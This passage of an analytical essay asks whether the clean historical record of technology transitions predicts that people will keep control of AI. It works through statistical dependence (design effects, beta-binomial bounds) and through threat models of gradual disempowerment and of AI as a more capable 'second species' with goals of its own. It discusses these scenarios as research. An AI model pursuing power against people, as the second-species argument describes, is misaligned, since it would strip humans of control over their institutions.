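Two models of economic growth differ in whether technologies succeed one another or coexist. The earlier model, *Gpt-Driven, Endogenous Growth* (Carlaw and Lipsey, 2006), treats growth as the result of a succession of general-purpose technologies. Research brings small improvements, and occasionally a new general-purpose technology interrupts them. The optimistic argument relies on a similar picture, in which society encounters a technology, absorbs it and moves on to the next.

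Five years later, the same economists modelled an economy in which several general-purpose technologies exist side by side and keep evolving. *Sustained endogenous growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies* (Carlaw and Lipsey, 2011) divides the economy into three sectors that use different technologies: pure research, applied research and consumption goods. In such an economy, a decade of strong growth reflects several technologies in combination, so it would be wrong to count it as a separate success for each.

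Carlaw and Lipsey also list "non-ergodic equilibria" among the article's keywords. A process is ergodic if one very long run shows how often each outcome would occur across many runs. In a non-ergodic process, early events can have permanent effects on what follows, so even a very long run may be untypical. If the history of technology is like this, its 11,000 years are in one respect a single observation, however many technologies they contain. But Carlaw and Lipsey were modelling economic growth. Their work supports the claim that technologies overlap, but it does not estimate how similar the social outcomes were.

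### Fewer successes are still successes

Optimists can reasonably reply that dependence lowers the effective number of cases without turning any success into a failure. If 25 transitions are worth only five independent ones, that is still equivalent to five successes and no failures, which is some evidence that the risk is low, as even one success would be. The observed failure rate is zero at either count, although the smaller count is consistent with a wider range of true rates.

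Galton's objection had the same limits. It gave Tylor reason to think he had fewer cases than he supposed, but it did not show that the customs were unconnected. According to Homer, the anthropologist Harold Driver re-examined one of Tylor's associations in 1966, using data on 277 North American peoples, and found that geography and history explained more of it than function did.

But an optimist who makes this reply can no longer treat the length of the list as a measure of confidence, and needs to estimate how many independent cases there are. The reply also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's default assumption that established patterns will hold unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. That evidence would have to be strong to change a forecast based on 25 independent successes, but fairly modest evidence about AI could be enough if there are only about five. This is what Manheim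 meant by saying that views about what is changing overwhelm the base rate.

Pessimists have to make the same concession. Manheim suggests that AI's harmful phase might be short, because agriculture's lasted 10,000 years and industry's about 100. This trend is based on only two points, and it is less secure than the base rate he distrusts. His broader claim, that transformative technologies often hurt people before they help them, depends on the same five cases, so one doubtful case makes a considerable difference. One commenter objected that electricity and telecommunications had spread much more smoothly than the others, and Manheim agreed that electrification was arguable.

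Choosing better cases would help only a little. *The Use of Cross-Cultural Research Methodology in the Study of Deep History* explains that researchers who compare cultures have learned that more careful sampling can't remove the effects of shared history, because human societies share too much of it. Those researchers had hundreds of societies to choose from, while keeping only one technology from each era and region on Lipsey's list would leave fewer than ten.

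The list leaves out some more independent cases because Lipsey dated technologies by their common use in the West. People began farming separately in the Near East, China and Mesoamerica, among other places, and invented writing separately in at least Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica. These cases are about as close to independent trials as we can find in history, and in each, humans still ran the institutions that followed. But they also have some of the poorest evidence about how people fared, and early farming villages were very different from an economy in which machines could do most of the thinking.

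## The view that AI is not another case of the same kind

Manheim accepts that AI belongs in the same class as steam and electricity, but objects that the class is too small. Other writers deny that AI belongs in that class. If they are right, it makes little difference whether the record contains five independent successes or 25.

### When past frequencies apply to the next case

Statisticians call the condition at issue exchangeability, a forecaster's judgment that the order and labels of the cases carry no information about the outcome. *On the de Finetti's representation theorem* (Serafino 2016) compares coin tosses with a footballer practising penalties. Two heads followed by three tails are as probable as the same five results in any other order. But players improve with practice, so three misses followed by two goals are more probable than the reverse order, and the footballer's average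 so far is a poor guide to the next kick.

Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable is reasoning as if each case were a toss of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, calls this a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. If θ is the coin's chance of failure, the probability of any particular sequence of n cases with k failures is the average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k), weighted by how plausible the forecaster finds each value of θ. Past cases are informative about the next one because they share its θ. Copying of the sort Galton suspected makes past cases less informative about θ, but if the next case has its own θ, past cases may not be informative about that case at all.

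Serafino uses a strictly alternating series of ones and zeros to show how a forecast based on frequency can go wrong. Suppose two forecasters have seen five of each, ending with a zero. One was certain from the start that the chance of a one was a half, and the other thought every value of that chance equally likely. Both now put the probability of a one at a half, although the next result is certain to be a one. They would make the same mistake after ten million results, because the frequency of ones would still be a half.

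An observant forecaster could spot that pattern, but a break that comes only with the next case is harder to spot. Suppose someone has drawn only white balls from an urn, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the next draw will come from a second urn, in which half the balls are black. The chance that the next ball is black is at least 10 per cent, whether they have drawn 25 white balls or 25 million.

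A technology can be exchangeable with its predecessors for one outcome, such as how fast it spreads, but not for another, such as whether people keep control of it. Optimists do not always treat past cases as exchangeable either. If societies have become better at using new technologies, as Kishtainy infers, then the order of the cases matters, as it does for the footballer's penalties but not for coin tosses.

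### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed reason for treating AI as a different case. It considers the optimists' objection that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare, and does not dispute that record. It answers that economies, states and cultures have served people reliably only because they needed people to take part, and that AI could end this need.

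The argument starts from the claim that these systems serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought. The implicit influence may be more important, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. Earlier machines left this arrangement in place because they either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and washing clothes. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums are worth doing. AI systems can increasingly do both. If they did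 nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to staff the police with people who might refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and kept order with machines would not have these constraints. Culture has also depended on people, so customs and ideologies that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. This would no longer hold if AI systems could create and spread ideas without people.

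Competition drives the process, because firms and governments that insist on keeping people in charge lose ground to those that don't. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can also pursue those rewards more effectively. Repairing one system can weaken another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. By the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, even if no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

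If this view is right, the reason for the clean record does not extend to AI, so the record is weak evidence about how the transition to AI will go. After every transition on Lipsey's list, rulers and employers still needed large numbers of people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's worst regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

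David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, defended it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who asked why people could not simply own the AI systems and live on the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. But he conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share forever. The loss in his example is also fairly mild, since he said the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer.

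### Slow diffusion and the comparison with electricity

In the LessWrong essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Scharfman argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that technologies spread slowly does not settle which class AI belongs in. Scharfman reads them as inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. But slow adoption is evidence about the institutions that adopt a technology, not about the technology, and a transformation can take decades and still be of a new kind. Scharfman grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

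*Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities either, so slow diffusion does not count against it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, relies heavily on the prediction that AI will begin to improve itself repeatedly within two to ten years.

Scharfman also argues that a predicted break with the past should not be dismissed just because earlier predictions of that kind failed. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would imply that no change can be larger than the largest so far. The Roman poet Lucretius described the same error in someone who thinks a small river is mighty because he has never seen a larger one.

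Scharfman puts AI in a new class on the grounds that every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI emulates it. That claim is too broad, since "computer" was once the job title of people who did calculations, and machines replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues make the weaker, more defensible claim that earlier machines took over narrow tasks.

Scharfman has better evidence from chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted contests between teams of one person and one computer, and until at least 2017 he argued that such teams beat the strongest computers. By Scharfman's account, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. In about 15 years, computers had gone from complementing the best players to being a substitute for them. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the computers' speed, and expect people to stay competitive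 in many other fields because human performance there is already close to the limit of what is possible. Scharfman replies that speed was not the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at around 40 per cent until the AI system AlphaFold raised it to about 90.

### A more capable species as the reference class

Some writers think AI is better compared to the arrival of a more capable species than to electricity. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out this "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo expects people to build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, with large-scale, long-term goals of their own. By default, these goals would conflict with what people want,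 which could leave humanity as only the second most powerful "species". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduced the argument to one premise, that such systems would be like a second, more powerful advanced species, and the conclusion "That's scary", but added that the logic is far from airtight.

The research group AI Impacts lists several objections. One is that being better than humans at a mental task is not enough for dominance, since calculators are better than any human at sums but don't dominate anyone. Another is that humans may owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to the culture they have accumulated and passed on. But AI systems learn from much of the same culture, which makes this objection less reassuring.

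Species can also benefit each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this kind of relationship, called mutualism. Mutualism between people and AI would require people to have something to offer, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they always will.

Species are no better than technologies as a source of base rates. In the most familiar examples, such as the decline of the chimpanzee, the more capable species is *Homo sapiens*, so by Galton's standard they are closer to one case than to many. Comparing AI to a second species also assumes that AI systems have goals of their own, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject in treating AI as a tool. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not rely on this assumption, so a reader can dismiss the second-species argument and still doubt that AI is the same kind of case as electricity.

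### Which differences matter

Every technology on Lipsey's list was new in some important way. Writing let people store words outside human memory, and the steam engine let them turn heat into motion. If novelty were enough to remove a technology from the class, nobody could have used a base rate for any of them. A difference matters only if it affects whatever made the earlier transitions turn out as they did. Deciding whether AI is exchangeable with the rest therefore requires an explanation of why the record is clean.

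Kulveit and colleagues' explanation, that institutions needed people, does not fit every case. Slave owners and feudal lords depended on other people's labour but treated those people terribly. Being useful seems to protect people only if they can also withhold their work. Democracies look after pensioners, who no longer work, although pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners.

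Another explanation is that people kept control through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. If those powers kept past transitions safe, and people retain them, AI may be the same kind of case as electricity. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less, as politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to recommend and draft laws. Elections also cannot explain most of the record, because 15 of Lipsey's 25 entries came into common use before the late 19th century, at a time when few people anywhere could vote.

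People may also have kept control by resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Expectations can also change outcomes, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke resistance long before anyone lost it.

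That is a gap in the argument, but filling it would not necessarily make the forecast more hopeful. Jedlička expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing to do but protest, governments might restrict their freedoms to survive.

### States that need their citizens less

Rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, provide some evidence of what happens when institutions need people less. Their governments live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties.

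Ross (2015) reviewed the literature on the political resource curse, which includes hundreds of studies, and found robust evidence that oil tends to make authoritarian regimes last longer. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, though the strength of the link varied considerably between regions and institutional settings. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) examined 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence of a political resource curse when they did not control for pre-existing institutions that promote democracy. The effect of oil may therefore depend heavily on the institutions a country had before the revenue arrived, as in Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one.

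These findings only partly support the mechanism. Oil removes much of a government's need for taxpayers but not its need for soldiers, police and officials, so AI could have a larger effect. But evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is not evidence that it can undo an established democracy. Many oil exporters are also neighbours with similar histories, so there are fewer independent cases than there appear to be. In all of these countries, power went to other people rather than to machines.

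For AI itself, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these measures would show whether institutions' need for people is falling. To test whether institutions then serve people less, researchers would have to compare countries where that need falls early with similar countries where it falls later.

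The claim that AI is different would gain support if governments that came to rely on AI profits cut spending on schools, restricted protest or refused to accept election defeats more often than governments that still relied on taxes from wages. It would lose support if labour's share of income fell a long way and public services, civil liberties and changes of government held up for decades. High wages would be weak evidence either way, because in a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Unless proponents commit in advance to measures other than wages, they are open to AgentMa's complaint that nobody can test the claim.

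## How many independent cases a clustered record is worth

A forecaster who accepts that AI is exchangeable with earlier technologies, at least on whether people keep control, can use the earlier record to estimate the probability of losing control of AI. The example in this section has 25 transitions with no failures, five in each of five eras. It is a rounded version of Lipsey's list, whose eras hold between one and seven technologies. Each era is a group, and outcomes in different eras are independent unless stated otherwise.

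### If all 25 cases were independent

Let p be the chance that a transition ends in failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but 25 cases are too few to show that p is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in reliability engineering, where many components never fail during a test and an estimate of zero is useless for guarding against failure.

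One standard response is to calculate an upper bound on p, the probability that a transition fails. If the transitions are independent and all have the same p, the chance that all 25 succeed is (1 − p)^25. This is 28 per cent if p is 5 per cent, so a clean record would be no surprise, but only 0.4 per cent if p is 20 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a 5 per cent chance. For n cases, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 11.3 per cent when n is 25.

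Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised a shortcut for this bound in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) explains that their "rule of three" replaces the exact formula with 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. For 25 cases, the rule gives 12 per cent, which is still close to the exact figure.

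The bound means that if p were above 11.3 per cent, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of being below 11.3 per cent. To get a probability for the next transition, a forecaster also has to say how plausible each value of p was before seeing the record.

Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession makes the simplest choice, which is to treat every value of p from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible at the start. After the clean record of 25 cases, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)^25, and the average of p with those weights is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. In general, the rule gives (failures + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) for a clean record, as if the forecaster had seen one failure and one success before the record began.

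The starting assumption is odd when taken literally, because it gives a 50 per cent chance that more than half of all transitions end in failure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give very different answers when no failures have been observed. One common alternative to Laplace's assumption puts extra weight on values of p near 0 and 100 per cent, and would give 1.9 per cent for the 25 transitions, about half of Laplace's figure. A more extreme version gives zero.

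Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what people already know. Their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the risk. But an older dye had caused reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and someone who initially expected the new dye to be about as safe would now estimate the risk at 0.022 per cent. Technology transitions have no comparable earlier record to start from, because the class already includes all the major technologies that people have lived through.

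An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a forecast. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had it. If the false-positive rate was as high as the rule of three allowed, the probability that she had it was 1.8 per cent. Winkler and colleagues used the test's record and the opinions of medical experts to estimate a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised the probability to 5.3 per cent. Using the seemingly cautious bound therefore lowered Casey's estimated risk by about two thirds. Similarly, 11.3 per cent is the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, not the expected risk.

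### Deriving the design effect

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. To see the effect of dependence, we can score each transition 1 for failure and 0 for success. The variance of a single score is σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of the 25 variances plus the covariance for every ordered pair of different transitions. Covariance measures how far two scores vary together.

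When the cases are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance of the total is 25σ². In the clustered record, each transition shares its era with four others and has covariance ρσ² with each, where ρ is the within-group correlation. This adds 25 × 4 = 100 covariance terms, so the variance of the total becomes 25σ² + 100ρσ² = 25σ² × (1 + 4ρ), which is 1 + 4ρ times the variance for independent cases. For groups of size m, the multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

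The statistician Leslie Kish named this multiplier the design effect in 1965. According to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, survey organisations need it because they interview several households in each district to save money, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

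The following table applies the formula to the 25 transitions. Its last two columns show the upper bound and the Laplace's rule estimate, both calculated from the effective sample size.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 25 | 11% | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 13.9 | 19% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 30% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 42% | 13.5% |
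| 1 | 5.0 | 5 | 45% | 14.3% |

Even a fairly low correlation of 0.2 between cases in the same era reduces the effective sample size by almost half, from 25. But the effective sample size never falls below five, because the calculation treats the five eras as independent of one another.

*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives the formula from a model in which every observation has the same variance and every pair in a group has the same correlation. Pairs of technologies are not all equally correlated. The steam engine and the railway were probably more closely tied than the airplane and lean production were. The formula still holds when correlations differ, provided ρ is their average over all the pairs in a group.

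### Unequal eras and links between them

Eras vary in size. Kalton and colleagues describe a version of the formula for unequal groups, which replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. In their example, a survey visits five districts and interviews 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The average is 20 households per district, but the squared sizes add up to 2,600, and dividing by 100 gives 26. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 2.25, while the plain average would give 1.95. The weighted figure is higher because it weights each district by its number of households, and the largest district has 40 of the 100.

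Lipsey's 25 entries, divided into the eras used earlier, form groups of 3, 4, 2, 2, 4, 2, 7 and 1. The squares of these sizes add up to 103, so the weighted group size is 103/25, or 4.1. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 2.6 and the effective sample size is 9.8, slightly larger than in the rounded example.

That division treats steam-age Britain and the 20th-century United States as unrelated. Someone who thinks Western institutions link everything since 1750 would put the 14 entries from that period in one group, the seven ancient entries in a second, and the four from the Middle Ages to the 16th century in a third. The weighted group size is then 10.4. With the same list and the same ρ, the effective sample size falls to 4.4 and the upper bound rises from 26 to 50 per cent.

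A less drastic way to allow for common institutions is to keep the five eras and assume a small correlation between transitions in different eras. Each transition shares its era with four others and has 20 outside it. With correlations of 0.5 within eras and 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 5, and the effective sample size is five. The weak correlations between eras add as much to the design effect as the strong ones within them because there are five times as many. Zipf and Valliant (2026) point out in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* that a small correlation can also have a large effect in surveys when groups are big.

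### Cases in sequence

Dividing history into eras also creates artificial boundaries. A technology from the end of one era may have more in common with the first technology of the next era than with the first of its own. Analysts can instead order the transitions chronologically and assume that each depends most on its immediate neighbours.

Let φ be the correlation between neighbouring cases. In the simplest model, cases two steps apart have a correlation of φ², cases three steps apart φ³, and so on. A case in the middle of a long sequence has neighbours on both sides, so the design effect is 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which adds up to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The effective sample size of n cases is therefore n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

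With 25 cases and φ at 0.5, this gives 8.3, the same as five eras with ρ at 0.5. With φ at 0.2 it gives 16.7, and with φ at 0.9 only 1.3. The formula slightly underestimates the number of independent cases in a short record, because cases near the ends have fewer neighbours. Summing the correlations exactly gives 8.8 when φ is 0.5 and 2.0 when it is 0.9. Even so, strong links in a sequence can reduce the number more than strong links within eras, because a sequence has no breaks where a new independent group begins.

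### Checking the shortcut against a full model

Putting an effective sample size into the formula for the upper bound is an approximation, because the design effect describes how much a failure rate varies, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. A forecaster can check whether the difference matters by fully modeling the dependence and calculating that chance directly.

The beta-binomial model is the usual choice. Each era has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Given that rate, the era's five transitions succeed or fail independently. If the beta distribution has parameters α and β, the average failure rate is p = α/(α + β), and the correlation between outcomes in the same era is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

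When ρ is 0.5, α + β equals 1, and the calculation is short. The first transition in an era fails with probability p. If it succeeds, that is some evidence that the era is a safe one, and the probability that the second fails drops to p/2. After two successes the probability of failure is p/3, and then p/4 and p/5. The chance that an era has no failures is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5).

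The probability that all five eras are clean is the fifth power of the product, so the bound is the value of p at which that probability equals 0.05. This gives 24 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from the shortcut.

The fractions explain most of the gap. In a clean era, the first success counts as one independent case, the second as about half a case, the third as a third, and so on, for a total of 2.3 per era, or about 11 in all. The design effect gives only 1.7 per era, or 8.3 in all, because it measures variation over every record that history might have produced. Some of those records contain eras in which nearly everything failed, which add a great deal to the variance of the failure rate. But the bound depends only on whether there are any failures, so it makes no difference whether an era has one or five. If p is 24 per cent, the chance of a clean record is 10 per cent under the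 design-effect shortcut and 5 per cent under the full model.

The shortcut also overstates the bound at other values of ρ, though by less. When ρ is 0.2, the full model gives 16 per cent and the shortcut gives 19. When ρ is 0.9, the figures are 40 and 42. The two methods agree when ρ is 0 or 1. The shortcut's forecast for the next transition is also too high. If every value of p is equally plausible at the start and ρ is 0.5, the full model gives about 8 per cent, while the shortcut version of Laplace's rule gives 9.7.

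Even the exact figure of 24 per cent depends on the shape of the beta distribution. Two other models show how much the shape matters when ρ is still 0.5:

- In half of all eras, on average, a single event decides all five outcomes together, and in the rest the five are independent. The bound is 21 per cent.
- Some eras are perfectly safe, and the others all share one high failure rate. The bound is 29 per cent, close to the shortcut's figure.

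The second model gives less reason for hope because the five clean eras could all have been safe ones, which would tell us little about the dangerous kind. Here too, the answer depends on how we specify the model, as Gelman warned about Baron's countries.

Cases in sequence show a similar gap. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked how confident an inspector could be in software that has to shut down a nuclear power plant safely, if it has passed every test but the tests were not independent. Their model is a chain in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous test failed. In terms of p and φ, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − φ)p)^(n − 1).

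The first case counts in full, and each later one counts as about 1 − φ of a case. For 25 transitions with φ at 0.5, the upper bound is 22 per cent, again well below the shortcut's 30 per cent. If φ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − p, and 25 successes count as exactly one.

### Why the record cannot reveal its own correlation

So far ρ has been an assumption, but estimating it from the record would be better. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, a paper on medical statistics, defines the correlation as the variance of the group averages divided by the overall variance of the observations. In a clean record, every transition scores 0, so every era averages 0 and both variances are zero. The estimate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

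A more sophisticated method would not help. If p is zero, a clean record is certain whatever ρ is. If p is above zero, many combinations of p and ρ fit the record equally well. In the beta-binomial model, for example, a failure rate of 10 per cent with ρ at 0.5 and a failure rate of 4.6 per cent with independent cases both give a clean record a 31 per cent chance, so the 25 successes cannot settle which is right.

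The record can still change a forecaster's opinion about ρ, but the size of the change depends on what the forecaster believed about p. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to complete independence and to complete agreement within eras, and thinks every failure rate equally plausible. The clean record then raises the probability of complete agreement from 50 to 81 per cent, because 25 independent successes would be very unlikely if the failure rate were high. A forecaster who started with the same odds but expected a failure rate of around 1 per cent would raise it only to about 54 per cent. Both results follow from the forecasters' prior beliefs about risk, so neither is a measurement of the dependence.

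In a second paper on software, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a system with no failures can sometimes deserve less confidence than one with a few. A few isolated failures among many successes suggest that failures do not come in clusters, which makes the successes stronger evidence of reliability. A badly flawed system would also produce a perfect record if its failures came in long runs and no run had started yet. They also found that if an assessor's initial confidence is too low, further tests without failures eventually reduce it. They guard against overconfidence by considering every set of starting beliefs that fits what the assessor can justify, then reporting the lowest level of confidence that any of them supports.

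A few failures would make ρ possible to estimate, but not to estimate well, because the history of technology has only five groups of five cases. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to trials that assign whole groups such as hospitals or villages to a treatment, warns that estimates of the correlation are often very imprecise, especially when there are few groups. Rare outcomes make this worse. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites an analysis of five trials of maternal and newborn care, whose groups averaged between about 4,000 and 28,000 people. Even with groups that large, the researchers who made the estimates considered them unreliable for maternal deaths.

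Survey designers usually take ρ from an earlier survey of a similar subject, but there is no earlier history of technology to take it from, so it has to be judged from how the cases are connected. Kalton and colleagues give examples of how ρ varies with the characteristic being measured. It is close to zero for age and sex, because you can predict almost nothing about a villager's age or sex from a neighbour's. For some other characteristics it is around 0.03 to 0.05. It can be high for access to a clinic in the village, because either everyone there has access or nobody does.

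A lasting loss of human control is more like the clinic than like age or sex, since it would count as a failure for every transition then under way in the society. This favors a high value of ρ for the modern eras, probably above 0.5. The argument is weaker for plant domestication and ore smelting, which spread through many separate communities over thousands of years, and for the speed of adoption, which can differ a good deal within one era.

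Choosing ρ therefore requires judgement, so a forecaster should show the result for several values. In the beta-binomial model, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the upper bound from 24 to 40 per cent. An optimist who quotes 11 per cent is in effect assuming that ρ is zero, which is harder to defend than 0.5 or 0.9.

### What one failure would change

The clean record depends on how one classifies the cases. The three-masted ship is the most obvious candidate for reclassification, because of the colonialism it made possible. Counting a lasting loss of control by the people of a whole region as a failure would change the record to one failure in 25.

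If one of the 25 cases were reclassified as a failure, the observed failure rate would rise from zero to 4 per cent. Laplace's rule would give 2/27, or 7.4 per cent, twice the earlier figure. The upper bound would rise from 11.3 to 17.6 per cent if the cases were independent, and from 24 to 31 per cent in the beta-binomial model with ρ at 0.5. For an independent record, reclassifying one case changes the bound slightly more than raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 does.

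Offsetting a failure would also take many more cases. Salako and Zhao, in their work on correlated tests, found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a given claim of reliability. For the transitions, a record with one failure would need about 40 independent cases to bring the upper bound back to 11.3 per cent. Reaching that total would take about 15 further successes, which is more than the number of entries Lipsey dates after 1750.

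One failure would still give very little information about ρ. It would rule out perfect agreement within eras, since the other four transitions in the same era succeeded. But the standard estimate, which compares the variation between eras with the variation within them, is exactly zero for any record with a single failure in equal groups. With a second failure, the estimate would depend on its era. If both failures were in the same era, the estimate would be 0.25 and the effective sample size 12.5. If they were in different eras, the estimate would be slightly below zero, and the 25 cases would appear to be fully independent. Reclassifying printing, which is from the same era as the ship, as a failure would therefore halve the apparent number of independent cases, while reclassifying the factory system instead would leave it almost unchanged.

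## What tests for dependence did to other findings from history

When every case in a record turned out the same way, researchers can't use the outcomes to measure how closely the cases are tied together. Incomes, literacy and trust do vary from place to place, so researchers can measure how much neighbouring places resemble one another and check whether a published finding still holds once they allow for the resemblance. Economists and psychologists have done this for dozens of well-known findings, and many became much less certain.

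### Historical persistence

Economists who study historical persistence look for effects of the distant past on the present. They have reported, for example, that African countries that lost more people to the slave trade are poorer today, and that German towns that had pogroms in the 14th century later gave the Nazis more votes. They usually use regression, which finds the line that best relates the modern outcome to the historical variable. Dividing the line's slope by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, gives a t-statistic. If the variables are unrelated and the cases are independent, the t-statistic is above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time, so economists call a result beyond those values significant at the 5 per cent level. Persistence studies often report t-statistics of 4, 5 or more.

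Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, suspected that dependence between neighbouring places could produce such numbers. Kelly (2019) had explained why in a paper with the same title. If height on a map represents the incomes of towns, the map shows rolling hills, because rich towns tend to have rich neighbours. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, has rolling hills too. With only a few hills on each map, those on one will often happen to match hills or hollows on the other. A test that treats every town as a separate case counts these few coincidences as hundreds.

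To see how often this happens, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values independently, but made nearby towns resemble each other about as much as they do in real data. The t-statistic was beyond 2 in 38 per cent of the simulations, beyond 3 in 21 per cent and beyond 4 in 8 per cent. To limit false findings to 5 per cent, a researcher would have to ignore every t-statistic smaller than 4.4.

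The same dependence made the variance of the average across all 250 towns about 20.5 times what it would be for independent towns. Because of this multiplier, called the design effect, the towns provided only as much information about the average as 12 independent ones. The average correlation between pairs of towns was only about 0.08 (from 1 + 249ρ = 20.5), but there are over 31,000 pairs, and their small correlations add up.

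Kelly's earlier paper examined a well-known study of Peru, which had found that household consumption differs by 28 per cent across the boundary of the area where colonial rulers conscripted labour for the mines. Kelly replaced the real consumption figures with random ones that had the same average and spread and were similar for neighbouring places. The random figures differed by at least 28 per cent across the boundary in 70 per cent of the simulations.

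### Placebo tests and a few large groups

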